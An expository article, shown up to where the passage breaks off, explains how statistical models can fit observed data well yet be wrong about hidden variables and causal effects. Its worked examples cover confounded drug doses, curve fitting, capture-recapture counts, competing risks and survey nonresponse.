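# Models that predict well but are wrong about hidden variables and causes

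## How a model can fit its data and be wrong about their causes

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how a set of data could have been produced. Economists use such models to forecast demand, epidemiologists to estimate how fast a disease is spreading, and engineers to build software that labels images or continues a text. Fitting a model means adjusting it to match the data as closely as possible. People then usually judge the model by how well it predicts more data of the same kind. A model can pass that test perfectly and still be wrong about things the data don't include, such as a hidden cause, the effect of a treatment, or what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. This is possible because fitting uses only the recorded quantities, and two models can make the same predictions about those quantities while describing different processes that produced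 them.

People often want to know about things their data doesn't record. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives examples from science, policy and AI. Margarine consumption may predict the divorce rate well, but a scientist wants to know whether one has anything to do with the other. An economist advising on a policy has to predict its effects, usually without data from a time when it was in force. A programmer who teaches a car to drive from recordings of an expert may want to learn the expert's preferences, but the recordings contain only the expert's actions. Anyone building an AI system to answer questions about unrecorded facts has the same problem.

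### Observables, effects and estimands

An observable is a quantity recorded in the data, while a latent variable appears in the model but not in the data. In a model of shoppers choosing drinks, the purchases are observables and each shopper's taste is latent. Many quantities in social science, such as trust or poverty, are abstractions, so researchers have to substitute something measurable. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that explaining and predicting differ because these substitutes are imperfect.

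Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, such as the slope of a line. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability that the model assigns to the data when it uses that value. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the value that makes this probability highest. When a model contains latent variables, the likelihood averages over their possible values, so they affect it only through the observed variables.

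A causal effect is the change in an outcome from setting a treatment to one value instead of another. Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for their outcome without it, so the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody sees both outcomes for the same person, so researchers mostly study averages. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) describes an imaginary family of 20 heart patients in which ten would die if everyone received a transplant and ten would die if no one did. The average effect is zero, even though transplants would kill six of the patients and save six others.

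A counterfactual is what would have happened under a treatment, policy or condition that did not occur. In their review *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) use a coin flip to show how a question about a counterfactual differs from an ordinary question about an intervention. A person is offered $10,000 for calling the flip correctly, calls heads, and loses. Heads and tails are equally likely to win, so the choice has no effect on average. But on this flip, the person would have won $10,000 by calling tails.

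Confounders, which are common causes of the treatment and the outcome, complicate both kinds of question. For example, motivated people may be more likely to enrol in a job-training programme and also more likely to find work without it, so comparing those who enrolled with those who did not mixes the effect of the programme with the effect of motivation. A common cause is the standard case, but researchers use the word "confounder" loosely, and *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) compares several candidate definitions. If an analyst has measured every confounder, a condition statisticians call "no unmeasured confounding", comparing people who are alike in all of them removes the problem.

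An estimand is the quantity an analyst wants to find, and an estimator is a rule that turns data into a number meant to approximate it. In the job-training case, the estimand might be the average effect of the programme on everyone eligible, and one possible estimator is the plain difference in employment between participants and non-participants.

### A drug that helps and appears to harm

Suppose that doctors prescribe a drug in varying doses. Let T be the dose, U the severity of the illness before treatment, and Y the patient's later health, each on a scale with an average of zero. Severity follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with variance 1), and the rest of the system is

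T = 0.5U + W, with Var(W) = 0.75

Y = T − 4U + e, with Var(e) = 1

where W and e are normal noise, independent of each other and of U. Sicker patients get larger doses. Each extra unit of dose improves health by 1 and each extra unit of severity worsens it by 4, so the true effect of the drug is +1. The hospital's records contain T and Y. Nobody wrote down U.

The dose has variance 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so it too is standard normal, and its covariance with severity is 0.5. That is enough to run the relation backwards and write U = 0.5T + V, where V is independent of T and has variance 0.75. This equation is about prediction: a large dose is a sign of a severe illness. Substituting it into the equation for health gives

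Y = T − 4(0.5T + V) + e = −T − 4V + e.

The last two terms are normal noise, independent of T, with variance 16 × 0.75 + 1 = 13. An analyst who fits a straight line to the records, Y = bT + r, with r as normal noise, will therefore find a slope of −1 and a residual variance of 13. The fitted model reproduces the joint distribution of T and Y exactly, including the variances of 1 and 14 and the covariance of −1, so there is no discrepancy for a test or chart to show.

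The line is correct as a forecast. Patients on higher doses do fare worse, and −T is the best possible guess of a patient's health from the dose alone. But it is a mistake to read the slope as the effect of the drug. That reading implies that raising every dose by one unit would lower average health by 1, when it would actually raise it by 1. It also gives wrong counterfactuals for single patients. For a patient with dose 1 and health −3, it implies that health would have been −2 at the average dose (0 on this scale), when it would actually have been −4.

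Wang and colleagues explain that a structural equation, which describes a causal mechanism, can look identical to a regression equation but also specifies what happens when someone sets the treatment from outside. The equation Y = −T + r is true as a regression but false as a structural equation.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the formula for this error, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias. The slope with U left out equals the slope with U included, plus the coefficient of U times the slope of U on T. Here that is 1 + (−4)(0.5) = −1. If the hospital had recorded severity, a regression of health on both dose and severity would have given the correct slope of +1.

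That correction depends on knowing whether severity affects dose or dose affects severity. Suppose instead that the drug made the illness more severe, so that U = 0.5T + V described a mechanism. All three variables would have the same joint distribution as before, but the total effect of the drug would now be −1, with a direct benefit of 1 and a harm of 2 through increased severity. The regression on dose alone would estimate this total effect correctly, and adding severity would make the estimate wrong. In the hospital's case, we can rule this out because severity came before the dose, but we could not have ruled it out from the joint distribution alone.

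The fitted slope can be wrong about the effect of dose even when the line predicts health well. In this example, dose accounts for only 1/14 of the variance in health. If the correlation between dose and severity were 0.99 instead of 0.5, and the variance of e were 0.01, with everything else unchanged, dose would account for about 96% of the variance. The fitted slope would then be −2.96, although the true effect would still be +1.

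In the original example, the likelihood even favors the wrong slope. Suppose the analyst fixes the slope at its true causal value of +1 and refits only the residual variance, which comes out at 17. The average log-likelihood per patient drops by half the logarithm of 17/13, or about 0.134. Over 1,000 patients, that typically makes the data less probable by a factor of around 10^58, so anyone who chose between the two slopes by fit would very confidently reject the true one.

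### Why more data does not cure it

This failure is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. Overfitting happens when a model is too flexible for the amount of data, so that it fits noise. Testing the model on new data from the same source reveals the problem, and training it on more data reduces it. Steinhardt contrasts overfitting with fitting a straight line to points on a curve. Even with more than enough points to fix the line, its slope depends on which stretch of the curve they came from, and more points from that stretch will not help the line predict elsewhere.

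The error in the drug example is harder to detect because the line has the right shape, and new patients from the same hospital fit it too. With 100 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −1.7 to −0.3. With a million, it runs from −1.007 to −0.993. Hernán and Robins warn that such an interval covers only random error, and that bias from confounding does not shrink as the sample grows, so the stated confidence turns into overconfidence. They report that some statisticians want to call the interval a "compatibility interval" for this reason.

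In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished statistical inference, which deals with the variability of finite samples, from identification, which deals with cases where "inference even from an infinite number of observations is suspect". A quantity is identified if the distribution of the observables and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. In the example, assuming that dose and health have no common cause identifies the effect, but at the wrong value of −1. If a hidden common cause of any strength is allowed instead, the records are compatible with every effect from large harm to large benefit.

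*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) concludes that only better data can ease an identification problem. Its clearest example is missing outcomes, because a larger sample also contains more of them. For the drug, better data would come from a trial that assigns doses at random. Severity would then be unrelated to dose, and 400 patients would give an estimate of +1, give or take 0.4. That margin is far wider than the one from a million hospital records, but it is centered on the correct effect.

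### Two meanings of "misspecified"

People can mean two different things when they call a model misspecified, and they often confuse them. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2026) gives precise definitions. In the paper, θ is the estimand and P is the true distribution of the observables. A model is the set of pairs (θ, P) that its assumptions permit, and the statistical model is the set of distributions P in those pairs.

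A model is statistically misspecified if P is not on its list of distributions, so that no setting of the model reproduces the data. It is substantively misspecified if the true pair (θ, P) is not on its list of pairs. (Andrews and colleagues call this second kind "econometric" misspecification and accept "substantive" as an alternative outside economics.) Statistical misspecification implies substantive misspecification, because a distribution that the model excludes cannot belong to any pair it permits. The reverse does not hold. In the drug example, the straight-line model permits the true P, but only in the pair (−1, P), and the true pair is (+1, P).

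Even a model with many testable implications can fit its data and be wrong about causes. Andrews and colleagues consider a model in which each person has their own baseline and their own response to treatment, and an experimenter assigns the amount of treatment at random. Among much else, this implies that the variance of the outcome is a quadratic function of the amount of treatment, which anyone can check. Suppose the assignment isn't actually random, and among people with the same baseline, everyone whose response lies on one side of the median gets no treatment. Their outcomes show only their baselines, so the data contain no information about their responses. The data look exactly like those from a proper experiment on a population in which everyone responds as the treated half do, so the analyst mistakes the treated half's average response for the whole population's.

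*Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) argues that a model which predicts badly is more likely to have missed some feature of the real process, though its full title restricts the safe use of prediction to models that are already "causally consistent". But fit, whether good or bad, is a crude guide to the size of a model's causal error. In a randomised trial with lopsided noise, a model that assumes normal noise is statistically misspecified, but its slope still converges to the true effect. *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of models, the small departures which standard tests of fit can detect are orthogonal to the ones that bias an efficient estimator (one that makes the best use of the data when the model is right).

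All of this assumes that θ has a true value. Andrews and colleagues make that an explicit condition, and *What Is Your Estimand?* says that researchers in every quantitative study should define their target "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". The average effect of a drug meets this requirement, but a parameter in a particular formula for a shopper's satisfaction may not, because it has no correct value if shoppers do not choose by that formula. Steinhardt makes the general point that calling a latent variable "the utility function" does not make it one. How much the same shoppers would buy at a higher price is a safer target, since it means the same thing whatever formula the analyst uses.

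Even causal effects can need careful defining. In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) consider a treatment whose effects spill over from one person to another. "The average outcome without treatment" might then mean the average when nobody is treated, or the average for a person who goes untreated while each of the others has an even chance of treatment. A researcher has to choose one of these definitions before asking whether a model gets the average wrong.

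Evidence that a model is right about hidden variables or causes has to come from something other than its fit to the data. Statisticians generate artificial data with known hidden variables and causes and check whether a method recovers them. Others compare an estimate from ordinary records with the result of a randomised trial of the same treatment. Economists can wait for a merger or a policy change and compare their models' forecasts with what happened, and epidemiologists could compare their estimates of COVID-19 infections with later surveys of antibodies in people's blood. With neural networks, researchers can build a small artificial world, train a network on observations from it, and test whether the network has learned how that world works or only how to predict the observations.

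## What fitting converges to when the model is wrong

With enough data, the maximum likelihood estimate depends only on how close each parameter value brings the model to the true distribution of the observables.

### The closest distribution in the model

Write x for the observables, p(x) for their true distribution, and q_θ(x) for the distribution that the model gives them when its parameters take the value θ. If the observations are independent, the log-likelihood divided by the sample size is the average of log q_θ(x) over the data. As the sample grows, this average approaches its expected value under p, which splits into two parts:

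E[log q_θ(x)] = E[log p(x)] − E[log(p(x)/q_θ(x))]

The first part does not involve θ. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. In the limit, maximising the likelihood is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence. Statisticians call the θ that minimises it the pseudo-true value, or θ*. The minimum is zero if the model includes the true distribution. Otherwise, fitting still converges to θ*, which gives the closest distribution to the true one, measured by KL divergence, that the model allows.

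In 1967, the statistician Peter Huber worked out how maximum likelihood estimates behave in large samples when the model is wrong. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), the econometrician Halbert White stressed that these estimates still converge to a well-defined limit, but that the limit may not be the quantity a researcher wants and the standard tests are invalid.

Bayesian methods also converge to θ*. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution over θ that expresses beliefs before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior. After n observations, the likelihood of θ relative to that of θ* is roughly e^(−nd), where d is the extra KL divergence of θ. Even if d is only 0.01, 10,000 observations reduce the odds on θ by a factor of about 10^43, which hardly any prior can offset. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises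 theorem under misspecification*, proved that in smooth models the posterior approaches a narrow normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and shrinks towards θ*. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, has a similar result for models that a finite list of parameters can't describe. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the smoothness assumptions for one broad class of models. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, show that a popular fast approximation to the posterior centres on the same point.

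But the posterior may never converge if several values of θ tie for the smallest divergence, as Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of heads, which are equally wrong. If the two values start out equally probable, the odds in favour of 3/4 are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails, and that difference never stops fluctuating. After 10,000 flips, a surplus of 100 heads would be unremarkable, yet it would give odds of about 5 × 10^47 to one in favour of 3/4, which is false. After more flips, the posterior may favour 1/4 just as strongly.

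### The term that fitting leaves out

Now let the model include a hidden variable z, so that it gives a joint distribution q_θ(x, z). The probability of x and z together is the probability of x times the probability of z given x. Taking the logarithm of the ratio p/q_θ turns this product into a sum, and averaging over the true distribution gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL of (x, z) = KL of x + the average over x of the KL of z given x

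The first term on the right measures the error about observables, and the second measures the remaining error about what is hidden. The likelihood contains only the first. Changing θ usually changes both, but the second does not affect the fit, so it can grow while the first shrinks.

A small first term guarantees good predictions of the observables. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability for any event differs from the true probability by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the divergence in x is 0.0002, the model's probability for any event involving only x is within one percentage point of the true probability.

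Nothing comparable limits the second term. Suppose that half of all people have a certain cough, and that 90% of people with the cough and 10% of people without it have an infection. A model with those two infection rates swapped can match the frequency of coughs exactly. Its first term is zero, but its second stays at about 1.76 however many coughs anyone records. If a model assigns zero probability to a hidden state that does occur, the second term is infinite.

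The same arithmetic applies to causal effects. Let x be each person's treatment and outcome, and let z be the outcome that person would have had under the other treatment. The average effect is an average over both x and z, so a model can fit x perfectly and still get the average effect wrong.

If a model is right about how z produces x, and θ is identified, driving the first term to zero also drives the second to zero.

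A researcher could try to aim at the joint distribution directly. Chen, Dellaporta and colleagues (2025) do this for data with recording errors in *Total robustness in Bayesian Nonlinear Regression*, using a different measure of distance. In their example of potassium's effect on blood pressure, the records contain the intake that people report, and the latent variable is their true long-term intake. The target is the joint distribution of true intake and blood pressure. Its latent part is unknown, so Chen and colleagues have to supply it with a prior and simulated values of the latent variable. The method therefore still needs information from outside the records. In their simulations and two studies of real data, it gave more stable estimates than rival methods as the recording errors grew.

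### A line fitted to a curve

In the simplest case in Steinhardt's post, the unobserved part is the rest of a curve, not a hidden variable. Suppose y = x² exactly, and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares to points with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Least squares is equivalent to maximum likelihood with normal noise of constant variance, so the line converges to the pseudo-true one. Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1, and the line is y = x − 1/6.

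This line accounts for 94% of the variance in y, and its typical error on new points from the same range is about 0.07. But at x = 2 it gives 1.83, when the true value is 4. If the original points had come from between 1 and 2, the slope would have been 3, and the line would have accounted for 99% of the variance. Neither slope is the true one, because the slope of the curve changes with x. A small increase in x raises y by about 2x times the increase, which is nothing at x = 0 and four times the increase at x = 2.

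Without noise, anyone who plotted the errors would notice the bend. But if y has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a standard test for curvature on 100 points between 0 and 1 will miss the bend about two times in three.

A bend like this can also make a model find a causal effect where there is none. Armstrong (2025), in *Misspecification in Econometrics*, considers a regression discontinuity, a design in which everyone above a cutoff, such as a test score, gets a treatment. If people just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise alike, a jump in outcomes there is the effect of the treatment. Armstrong simulated data in which outcomes followed a smooth curve with no jump, and fitted a separate straight line on each side. The lines didn't meet at the cutoff, which gave an estimated effect of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.096, about four standard errors from the true value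 of zero. Responding to the idea that misspecified models are roughly right, Armstrong writes that this is surely not an "approximately correct" finding.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. When the model is wrong, the estimate varies around θ*, so confidence intervals narrow around θ* as the sample grows. For the hospital records, they narrowed around −1.

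The usual formula can get even the width wrong. For a model with one parameter, let V be the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at θ*, which measures how sharply the fit worsens on either side. Let J be the variance of the score, meaning the slope of each observation's log-likelihood at θ*. A first-order approximation gives

estimate − θ* ≈ (average score)/V

so the variance of the estimate is about J/(nV²). With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the formula becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n. Statisticians call it the sandwich variance, because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. In a correct model V equals J, and the formula reduces to V⁻¹/n, which is what ordinary standard errors use. It is also the variance of the Bayesian posterior in large samples, whether or not the model is correct.

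Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the difference with a model that assumes normal data with variance 1. If the true variance is different, the model's 95% Bayesian interval for the mean has the right centre but the wrong width. It will contain the true mean only about 49% of the time if the true standard deviation is 3, and more than 99.9% of the time if it is 0.5.

Correcting the width can greatly improve how often intervals contain the true value. Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, simulated 10,000 datasets in which the noise around a straight line grew with x, then fitted a model with constant noise. With 500 observations in each dataset, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true slope 68% of the time, and sandwich intervals contained it 93% or 94% of the time. The correction needs a reasonable amount of data, however. With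 ten observations, the usual sandwich intervals contained the true slope only about 65% of the time, because they don't account for the uncertainty in the estimate of J.

But the sandwich correction doesn't change the value the estimate converges to. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng (2011), in *Robust Inference for Misspecified Models Conditional on Covariates*, explain that in a regression the corrected standard errors are valid for the best linear approximation, averaged over the population of x. For y = x², that approximation has a slope of 1 in one population and 3 in the other. In *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009), the statistician David Freedman objected to the way researchers use these standard errors. If the model is nearly right, the correction is unlikely to help much, because the ordinary standard errors are nearly right too. If the model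 is badly wrong, the correction may fix the variance of a parameter that is probably meaningless except as a description of the data.

King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, suggest a better use for the sandwich. A large gap between the sandwich and classical standard errors shows that the model is wrong somewhere, and it takes "considerable optimism" to assume that the fault has biased nothing else. This check works only when the model misdescribes the observed variables. In the hospital example, where a helpful drug appeared harmful, the straight line described the records correctly. V and J are therefore equal, and the two standard errors match, even though the slope has the wrong sign.

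Making fewer assumptions doesn't necessarily help. Economists sometimes model two firms deciding whether to enter a market that can support only one of them, without specifying which will enter. Such a model usually yields a set of parameter values rather than a single one. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, warn that if the model is wrong, this set can be much too small or even empty. Readers may then mistake a small set for evidence that the data are informative.

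### Steinhardt's argument about latent variables

Steinhardt's main concern is a two-step procedure common in economics and machine learning. An analyst first chooses θ to predict the observed outcomes, averaging over the latent variable, and then uses the fitted model to infer the latent variable. In a model of shoppers choosing drinks, the second step estimates each shopper's utility for each drink, a number measuring how much they value it. Steinhardt asks what happens if people prefer cold drinks on warm days and nobody recorded the temperature.

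Suppose half of all days are warm. Let g be how much more a shopper values a cold drink than a hot one, and let the probability of choosing cold be given by the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−g)). On warm days g is 2.2, so 90% of shoppers choose cold. On cool days g is −2.2, so 10% do. The records contain one purchase from each of many days, without dates, and each day's temperature is independent of the others. Half of the purchases are cold drinks. A model with a single value of g fits these records perfectly with g = 0, which means that shoppers are indifferent, even though no shopper is indifferent on any day.

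The mistake matters as soon as the shop changes its prices. Suppose the owner knows that a certain price rise for cold drinks will lower g by 1. The fitted model predicts that cold drinks will fall from 50% of purchases to 27%, but they will actually fall only to 40%, because most shoppers have a strong preference for or against cold drinks and a small change in price won't alter their choice.

Steinhardt describes this as moving utilities closer together, and mentions two other possible distortions. If something in the records is correlated with warm weather, such as sales of sunglasses, the analyst may conclude that people who buy sunglasses especially like cold drinks. Or the fit may leave more uncertainty about everyone's utility. Steinhardt expects a mixture of all three in practice, and gives timber auctions as a case with more at stake. To predict how bidders would behave under new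 auction rules, the designer has to know what the timber is worth to them.

According to the post, the two-step procedure recovers the right distribution of the latent variable if the model is "well-specified". But the post's formal definition rules out only statistical misspecification. The model with a single g meets that definition even though it is wrong about every shopper. The claim holds if the model is also right about the latent variable and the data identify the model's parameters.

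As a remedy, Steinhardt proposes counting a value of θ as good if it predicts well across many counterfactual distributions, including those the interventions of interest would produce. No straight line could pass this test for y = x² on both ranges, and the single-g model would fail it at the first price rise. A model that passed might still contain latent variables that match nothing real, but any feature of them that would affect behaviour in one of the situations considered would have to be correct.

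Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model to this standard, "since we typically won't observe the counterfactuals". A commenter on the post doubted that the standard gets around misspecification at all, because researchers who want to know a counterfactual still have to worry about whether their model is right. The commenter also warned against treating a robust correlation as a causal one. Siblings' eye colours are very reliably correlated, but neither causes the other. Steinhardt's standard can handle that case only if the list of situations includes changing one sibling's eye colour.

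Another commenter argued that a capable AI system would try other curves if a line didn't fit. This works for the quadratic, where the line's errors reveal the bend, but not for the drinks, because the single-g model already fits the purchases perfectly and there are no errors to learn from.

### When a wrong model gives the right answer

Misspecification is sometimes harmless. Hoff and Wakefield describe a large class of models, called exponential families, for which the pseudo-true value gets certain averages exactly right. These models have the form

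q_θ(x) = h(x) exp(θ₁g₁(x) + … + θ_k g_k(x) − c(θ))

where the g's are chosen functions of the data and c(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the smallest KL divergence, the derivative with respect to each θ_j is zero. Working this out gives E[g_j(x)] under the model equal to E[g_j(x)] under the true distribution, for every j. For the normal distribution the functions are x and x², so a fitted normal has the right mean and variance in large samples, whatever the shape of the data. Gouriéroux, Monfort and Trognon give a necessary and sufficient condition for this kind of fit to recover means and variances.

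The guarantee covers only those averages. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour and a variance of 1 hour squared. The fitted normal has the correct mean and variance, but about 16% of its waiting times are negative.

The guarantee is also about the recorded data, which may not be what the researcher cares about. In Armstrong's example, most of the data come from a normal distribution and a small share comes from another source. Suppose 95% of survey answers average 0 and the other 5% average 20. A fitted normal has a mean of 1, the correct average of all the answers. 1 may be the right number if the unusual answers come from people who really are different, but the right number is 0 if they come from people who didn't take the survey seriously. The answers have the same distribution in both cases, so the researcher has to decide between them on other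 grounds.

Random assignment protects causal estimates in a similar way. Researchers often regress an outcome on a treatment and some background variables, such as age, and may well get the role of age wrong. Armstrong explains that the coefficient on the treatment is still a weighted average of true effects if the average treatment at each age is a linear function of the background terms in the regression. In a trial where everyone has the same chance of treatment, that average is constant, so the condition holds. Even if the outcome depends on the square of age, or on something nobody measured, the coefficient converges to the average effect, because neither is related to who got the treatment.

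If both the chance of treatment and its effect differ between groups, a regression that adjusts for group can converge to something other than the average effect. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of young and old people and treats half of the young but only a tenth of the old. The treatment does nothing for the young and raises the outcome by 10 for the old, so the average effect is 5. A regression that includes age group weights each group's effect by the variance of treatment within the group, which is 0.25 for the young and 0.09 for the old. Its estimate of the effect converges to about 2.6. To get 5, the researcher can estimate the effect in each age group separately and average the two.

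## Different hidden explanations that fit the data equally well

Suppose that 1,000 people in a town have a disease, and the health department tries to count them using one list from hospitals and another from laboratories. Half of them each have a 0.8 probability of appearing on any given list. The other half have milder symptoms, and for them the probability is 0.2. For any one person, being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. The number of people on both lists should then be about 500 × 0.64 + 500 × 0.04 = 340, and the number on neither should be about 500 × 0.04 + 500 × 0.64 = 340.

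The department doesn't know about the two types, so it uses a model in which everyone has the same chance of being on a given list. Of the 500 people on the laboratory list, 340 are also on the hospital list, so the department concludes that the hospital list covers 68% of all cases. That implies a total of 500/0.68, or about 735 cases.

| | True expected count | Equal-chance model |
|---|---|---|
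| Both lists | 340 | 340 |
| Hospital list only | 160 | 160 |
| Laboratory list only | 160 | 160 |
| Neither list | 340 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 735 |

The model fits all three observed counts exactly but estimates 75 missed cases when the true number is 340. A third model, with the same 735 people plus 10,000 who never see a doctor, would fit just as well. Statisticians call models observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the observed variables but differ on the hidden ones.

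### More lists, same problem

A third list would show that the equal-chance model is wrong. If the new list works like the other two, about 260 people would be on all three lists, 240 on exactly two and 240 on exactly one. An equal-chance model that matched the first two numbers would predict only about 74 people on exactly one list.

A different population could produce the same counts. Suppose it has 820 people, and 180 of them are certain to be on every list while the other 640 have an even chance of being on each. Of the 640, about 80 will be on all three lists, 240 on two, 240 on one and 80 on none. Adding the other 180 gives the observed counts of 260, 240 and 240 again. The lists miss 80 people in this population and 260 in the true one.

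Let N be the size of the population and p a person's chance of being on each list. The expected number of people on any one list is N times the average of p. The expected number on any given pair of lists is N times the average of p², and so on up to the expected number on all the lists. These products determine all the observed counts, so a smaller N with larger averages can produce the same data.

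Ecologists face this problem when they estimate the size of an animal population by repeatedly catching, marking and releasing animals. Link (2003) showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that reasonable models can predict almost identical observations from populations of very different sizes, so even a very large sample may not be enough to tell which model is right.

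Models that fit capture–recapture data equally well can disagree about how many animals were missed, even when no animal is almost impossible to catch. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives an example in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point in six attempts. In one model, the chance of capture on each attempt varies between animals and is spread evenly between about 0.01 and 0.76. In the other, there are three types of animal, with chances of about 0.16, 0.45 and 0.69. The two models imply exactly the same distribution of captures among the animals caught, but for every 100 of those animals, the first implies that 22 others were missed and the second 15.

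The gap in the estimated number of missed animals can be much larger between two standard families of curves for the capture probabilities, the beta and the logit-normal. Link took a logit-normal curve and found the beta curve closest to it, by KL divergence, in its predictions for the observable data. After five capture attempts, the two agreed to within about 0.001 on the share of caught animals that had been caught once, twice, and so on. For every 100 animals caught, the logit-normal model implied that 83 had been missed, and the beta model implied 156.

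In reply, *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gave conditions under which the population size is identified within a given family of curves. Link answered that the problem remains when researchers compare one family with another, as *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) recounts. An ecologist could use the 2006 result if they knew that the beta family was the right one, but they couldn't learn that from the capture data.

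Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argue that the complete likelihood, which includes the population size itself, overcomes the problem. In principle, the total number caught provides some extra information. In the three-list example, the standard deviation of the total from study to study would be about 14 if the population were 1,000 and about 8 if it were 820. But a department that does the study once has only one total, so it can't tell how much the total varies.

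### Causes of death and missing answers

Doctors may want to know how long people would live if one cause of death disappeared. Suppose that cancer and heart disease are the only causes, and that each person has two ages, one for each disease, at which that disease would kill them if the other didn't. The records contain only the earlier age and the cause of death. The usual analysis assumes that the two ages are independent.

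In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) proved that for any such records, there is a model with independent ages that reproduces them exactly. Researchers sometimes took a good fit as support for independence, but Tsiatis pointed out that it "cannot be considered as any kind of confirmation", because a model with independent ages can fit well even when the ages are dependent.

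In Tsiatis's example, the probability of escaping cancer until time t₁ and heart disease until time t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

If heart disease didn't exist, the probability of surviving to time t would be exp(−0.1t), or 37% at t = 10. The last term means that people who resist heart disease longer tend to die of cancer sooner. Among people still alive at time t, the death rate from cancer is therefore 0.1 + 0.02t. An analyst who assumes independence will treat this as the death rate without heart disease and calculate a survival probability of exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), which is 14% at t = 10.

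*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which background information about each person restores identification in two standard kinds of model. In one of them, each background variable multiplies the death rate by the same factor at every age.

Survey researchers have a similar difficulty with people who don't answer. Missingness is informative if it depends on the missing answer itself, even among people whose recorded answers are the same. For example, opponents of a proposal may be more likely to say "don't know". *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that every model with informative missingness has a counterpart without it that fits the data equally well. The counterpart keeps everything the fitted model implies about the recorded answers and about which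 questions people skip, but its distribution for the missing answers depends only on the recorded answers. The fit is the same because the likelihood averages over the missing answers.

They illustrate the theorem with a survey of 2,074 people, taken a month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia in December 1990. The survey asked whether people favoured independence and whether they would vote. Staying at home would count as a no, so the aim was to estimate the share of people who would both turn out and vote yes.

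Molenberghs and colleagues compared nine models of the missing answers. Four of these matched the recorded answers exactly and had the same likelihood, but estimated the yes share at 74%, 76%, 82% and 87%. The 95% confidence intervals for the lowest and highest estimates, 66% to 83% and 85% to 88%, didn't overlap. The models disagreed because they filled in the missing answers differently. For instance, 159 people said they would vote but didn't give an opinion on independence. One model counted about 3 of them as supporters, and another about 151.

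All four models have the same counterpart that assumes missingness is not informative, and it estimates 89.2%. The actual result was 88.5%. A simpler model came even closer, at 88.4%, though its log-likelihood was 36 lower than that of the four models, which fit perfectly. Molenberghs and colleagues see the result as support for assuming in a main analysis that missingness is not informative. The vote does provide some support, but the survey data do not, because a model that estimated 74% fit them just as well.

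### Unemployment that seems to feed on itself

Unrecorded differences between people can also look like changes within each person. Suppose half of the people who lose their jobs have a 50% chance of finding work each month, the other half have a 10% chance, and these chances never change. In the first month, 30% of them find work. In the second month, 24% of those still unemployed do, and in the sixth month, 12% do. The rate falls because the people with better chances leave first. The same figures would result if everyone were alike and each month of unemployment made it harder to find a job. An employment office that got people back to work quickly would protect their later chances only in the second case.

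In the lecture slides *Multistate Duration Models*, Heckman (2023) proves that ignoring unobserved differences between unemployed people always biases the estimated trend in their chances of finding work downward. He also points out that, contrary to a common claim, data can sometimes distinguish these differences from a real fall in each person's chances. If each person's chances stay constant, the share still unemployed must follow a particular kind of curve, so a rise in the overall rate of finding work would rule out constant chances. But a curve of that kind doesn't prove that chances are constant, and Heckman gives an example that could also come from chances that fall over time for each person.

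Economists usually handle unrecorded differences between people by assuming a distribution for the hidden trait. Heckman and Singer (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions*, found that the estimates are very sensitive to the distribution chosen, and developed a method that estimates it from the data instead. On a sample of unemployed workers, the results of their method agreed with the standard theory of job search, while those of the conventional methods did not. The choice of distribution can therefore change the conclusion, but agreement with a theory is weaker evidence for a method than agreement with a known answer. The method also needs assumptions about the rest of the model, such as how a person's chances of finding work can change over time.

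### Theories that recommend different policies

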